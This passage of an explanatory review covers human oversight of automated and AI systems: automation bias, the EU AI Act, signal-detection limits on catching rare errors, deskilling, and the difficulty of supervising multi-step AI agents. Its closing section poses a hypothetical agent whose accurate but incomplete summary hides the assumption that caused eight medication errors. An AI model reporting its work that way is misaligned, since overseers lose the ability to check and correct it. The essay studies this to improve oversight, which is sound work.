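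Warning people about automation bias does not seem to eliminate it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. This is unsurprising, because people who know they tend to over-rely on a system may still not know which of its diagnoses is wrong. The bias may also leave a person's overall accuracy unchanged, as Benk and Miller found when recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required.

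This part of the Act will be hard to enforce for a similar reason. To show that a system biased someone's decision, a court would need to know what that person would have decided without it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. It also argues that the Act concentrates on the supplier and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The breast radiologists, for example, knew that their tool made mistakes, but they had three minutes per patient, and a warning label would not have given them more time.

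### Why watching is harder than doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge gave several reasons why people are bad at overseeing automated systems. After about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. People who control a process by hand also develop a sense of its current state that someone who only watches it lacks. Some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over during an emergency does not have that time.

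She also argued that if a computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, the person cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. In the terms of the plausibility transition model, the overseer then has little more than a feeling of plausibility to rely on.

In *Automation Surprises* (1997), the aviation researchers Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings describe automation surprises, in which a machine does something its operator did not expect. A surprise starts with a gap between what the operator thinks the system is set to do and what it is doing. The gap can grow unnoticed because the system may change its own behaviour and give little feedback about it.

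The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people, probably shows how small the initial gap in understanding can be. The same knob set either the angle or the speed of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators could not establish for certain what the pilots had done, but one likely explanation was that they meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, which was far too fast. If so, their frame was reasonable and they entered the number they intended, but, like the crew of Flight 447, they may not have realised which mode the aircraft was in.

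Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of being "out of the loop" in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with an expert system that took over varying amounts of the task, and then the system failed. Those who had worked with full automation were slower to decide by themselves. They had noticed the relevant information about as well as the others, but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving solutions instead of actively working on the problem.

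*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, tested whether drivers would take over when an automated car failed. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour, then failed to respond to a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Neither reminders to pay attention nor explicit instructions about the car's limits prevented these crashes.

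On paper, these drivers had most of what Article 14 requires, since they had learned about the system's limits, could see the problem, and could brake. But after half an hour in which the car had handled everything, they apparently had no reason to think it would not handle this object. The share who would crash on a real road could be lower, because people on a test track may assume that nobody will let them get hurt. Still, the result is good evidence that watching the right place is not enough for oversight.

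A physician usually has more time than these drivers, and she can stay in the loop by examining the child and forming her own view. That view also matters if she overrides the system, because while a driver who overrides a car only has to brake, a physician who rejects "heart failure" still has to work out what is wrong with the child. If she has been checking the system's diagnosis instead of making her own, she may have no other frame for explaining the symptoms.

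### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions and compare them with Article 14.

| Condition | What it means | How the physician could lack it | Closest part of Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | The hospital starts treatment before she has reviewed the diagnosis | (d), (e) |
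| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, the risk and what would reduce it | She cannot see which scan the system used | (a), (b), (c) |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She is at the end of a night shift and cannot concentrate | (b), (d), (e) |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her manager rewards her for speed | Little direct equivalent |

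A person overseeing an AI system needs real causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button, or a review that nobody takes into account, a "pseudo-option". They also describe how an overseer's intentions can conflict, as when a manager must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the strongest candidates. If the system underrates some applicants, correcting this may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper.

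The first three conditions are also the ones many philosophers require for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A hospital therefore cannot make a physician morally responsible for a system's mistakes just by giving her the title of overseer. If she has no time to look at the scan, she lacks epistemic access, and more of the responsibility lies with whoever set her workload. Sterz and colleagues note that legal responsibility may be different.

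People seem to feel less responsible for an automated system's failure when they had no meaningful choice in overseeing it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. This finding is about how people felt, so it does not show that giving overseers a choice prevents crashes.

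Requiring overseers to justify their decisions may make them more careful, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let a doubtful output stand to avoid writing one. A hospital could reduce this effect by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those in which the overseer agreed with the system.

The four conditions help explain why an oversight arrangement fails, but they are less useful for predicting whether it will work. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient". If a well-trained physician misses a wrong diagnosis, one can always say afterwards that her epistemic access was insufficient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard that is easier to test, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

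Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. *Error detection* requires the person to find wrong outputs while the system appears to be working. *Synergy* requires the person to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. The drivers on the test track show that even handover can be difficult when the system gives no alert that it has failed.

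### Detecting errors when they are rare

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's job as signal detection. This separates two problems that the word "vigilance" tends to blur. An overseer may fail to see that anything is wrong (a problem of sensitivity), or may see it and let it pass (a problem of the criterion).

The approach also shows why oversight gets harder as systems improve. Suppose a system makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which only 10 are wrong, and a physician has a sensitivity (*d'*) of 1.37. She can set her criterion low or high:

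| | Low criterion | High criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses she challenges, out of 10 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| Right diagnoses she challenges, out of 990 | 198 | 20 |
| Share of her challenges that are justified | 3% | 11% |

With the low criterion, she catches most of the errors, but 97 per cent of her challenges are mistaken. She and her colleagues would probably tire of this. If she becomes more selective, she misses most of the errors. To catch 7 of the 10 with only 20 unnecessary challenges, she would need a *d'* of about 2.6, nearly twice her current level. Telling her to be more alert would probably just move her from the right-hand column to the left.

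A hospital can raise the physician's sensitivity only by giving her better evidence or helping her use it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the relevant cues are available, whether the overseer notices them and whether she interprets them correctly. The data/frame model suggests that these steps are not fully separate. If the physician already believes that a child has heart failure, she may not recognize a fever on the chart as evidence.

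Another option is to send her fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system returns a set of possible answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people choose more accurately this way than from the full list of options. But if the true answer is outside the set, the method fails in the same way as the Kosovo planners' list of explanations.

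Langer and colleagues extend the account to unfair outputs, which an overseer can detect only with a standard of fairness. A single decision may also show no sign of unfairness. Suppose a hiring system invites 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 equally qualified women. A manager who reads the applications one at a time sees 300 rejections, each of which might be defensible, so someone has to look at the totals to notice the difference.

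Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among several groups. A radiologist might correct one patient's report, while developers look for a decline in performance over many patients and a compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal duties. The groups have to share information, and dividing the work creates a risk that each will leave a problem to another. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their scheme to a hiring system with two official overseers.

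### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Green thinks that requiring human oversight may do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other official documents on government algorithms from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly do not have.

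He cites police in London who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode pretrial assessment software when it recommended releasing defendants, which increased detention. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. So a person who regularly disagrees with a system is not necessarily correcting its mistakes.

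Green's larger objection is that oversight makes a flawed system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own judgment. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that can only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway.

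Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the leaders who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the officers who acted on its match.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, and that critics should not dismiss oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective. They cite child-protection workers in Allegheny County, who were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong. Green considers this study an exception. Later trials in Allegheny and Northampton found signs of benefit when workers saw risk scores, but they compared people who had scores with people who did not. A test of oversight would compare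 the algorithm's decisions alone with the same decisions after people had reviewed them.

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight lead officials to relax their scrutiny of AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly answers this concern by treating oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements, so a company cannot use a human reviewer to excuse an inaccurate system. Officials may still relax their scrutiny. Green's examples, such as *Loomis*, show that this can happen but don't establish how often it does.

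His own proposal leaves more room for oversight than his criticism suggests. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. Some uses would remain unacceptable however well people checked them, because greater accuracy would not make them just. The EU's data protection supervisor takes a compatible position, warning that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to avoid accountability (EDPS, 2025).

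The practical dispute is therefore mostly about who has to prove what, and when. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes how hard it is to find a suitable test. A checklist is cheap but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments in every workplace would be expensive. A hospital could reasonably compromise by measuring physicians' *d'* and criterion on past cases. This would not reproduce the pressure of a real shift, but it could show that oversight was failing even under easier conditions.

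### Whether using AI erodes the knowledge overseers need

Overseers need to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and they may lose that knowledge if a system does the work for them. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who only monitors a process can become an inexperienced one. She added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

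The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that points out suspicious growths, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* it in the three months before and after its introduction.

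*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. AI was still linked to the lower detection rate after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69).

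This does not prove that the software made the doctors worse, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone, and the patients, the season or something else at the centres may have changed. The study also covered only one country and two short periods. If AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have started to search less actively, and a reminder or some practice without the software might then reverse the effect quickly.

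The review found no other study with direct evidence on this question. Researchers in Norway have since run a prospective trial, and in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* they still describe the evidence as scarce. They note that randomised trials led doctors to expect the software to increase detection, but more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

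Pilots are a useful comparison because they have worked with automation for much longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

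The skills that suffered were mostly sensemaking skills. This is worrying for oversight because an overseer needs to recognise failures more than she needs manual skill. But the study tested its 16 pilots only once, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost, and those who daydreamed may have been weaker at these tasks to begin with.

An organisation may not notice that its staff have lost skills while its system is running. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to manage its clients' fixed assets. The accountants could no longer do the work properly, but this became clear only when the firm gave up the software. A hospital could find out sooner by having physicians diagnose some cases without AI and tracking the results. This would also give the physicians practice, though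 more patients would be misdiagnosed if the system is more accurate than they are.

The remedy is less clear for physicians who have used AI since they were students, because they may never acquire the skill. Exercises such as ShadowBox could show them how experts interpret difficult cases, but studies of such training have mostly measured how closely trainees agree with the experts.

### Supervising AI agents

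The physician oversees a system that gives her one diagnosis at a time, whereas an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that they complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. Someone who reviews such a task afterwards has to reconstruct a long series of decisions and cannot assume that the agent succeeded.

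*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight assume that the system gives its output to a person. In those models, a person approves each decision ("in the loop"), monitors the system and steps in when necessary ("on the loop"), or sets its goals and reviews its overall performance ("over the loop"). Monitoring an agent requires a way to tell a bad action from one that is merely unusual. This is difficult because there may be good reasons for a capable agent to do something its supervisor has never seen.

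Approving every action soon becomes impractical. If an agent takes 600 actions and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the approvals take more than three hours, and the person may stop reading the requests long before the end. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

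Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each of an agent's actions to monitoring it and intervening when needed. This could be a sensible way to use limited attention, since a person who has seen an agent work many times knows better where it tends to go wrong. The figures do not show whether these users interrupted at the right moments, or how many mistakes they missed while the agent ran unattended.

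Reviewing a plan in advance takes less time, but a plan can be plausible and wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues studied 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out where necessary. But people easily trusted bad plans that looked plausible. A plan is a kind of frame, and someone who approves it has not yet seen any data that might contradict it.

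Finding a mistake afterwards is hard even for specialists. Will Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers of agent teams for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). The developers had trouble finding where an error had started in long conversations between agents. The researchers then built a tool that let people return to an earlier message, change it and run the task again from there, and tried it with 14 participants. Being able to rerun a step was important to the participants because they could use it to test an explanation of the error.

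Most supervisors will probably read a summary of an AI system's work. Suppose a hospital has an agent update patients' medication lists from pharmacy records overnight. In the morning, a pharmacist reads that the agent updated 400 lists and resolved every conflict. The summary is true, but the agent resolved the conflicts by assuming that the latest entry was always right. For eight patients, the latest entry was an old prescription that a clerk had typed in late.

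The summary contains no false statements and nothing that would surprise the pharmacist, but it leaves out the assumption she would need to know about to question the result. The supervisor in the military radio exercise was in much the same position. An agent may also leave out an assumption because nothing in its work marked it as one.

A better summary would list the agent's assumptions, the data that did not fit and how the agent handled them, and any actions that would be hard to undo. Ghosh and colleagues' results on hidden assumptions offer some support for this. The pharmacist should also check some lists that the summary gives her no reason to suspect. If she picks 50 of the 400 at random, she has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the eight mistakes, though she would still have to compare each list with its source to recognise one.

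All this takes time that the agent was supposed to save. Jain notes that checking and correcting AI systems can cancel out the gains from using them, and suggests counting the time and mental effort spent on this work when measuring a team's performance. A hospital that counts only the hours the agent worked will underestimate the time and effort the task takes, and may give the pharmacist too little time to do her part.

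Teams of agents are harder to oversee, because a mistake may come from how they interact rather than from anything one agent did. Gaube and colleagues think that overseeing such systems in real time may not be feasible, and that organisations may have to limit in advance what the agents can do. For example, the hospital could let the agents propose changes to the medication lists but not make them.

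Such limits also make it easier to stop an agent safely. If the pharmacist stops an agent after it has changed 250 of the 400 lists, the hospital has a mixture of old and new lists, and nurses may not know which they are reading. Stopping the agent is safe only if she can also see which lists it changed and restore them.
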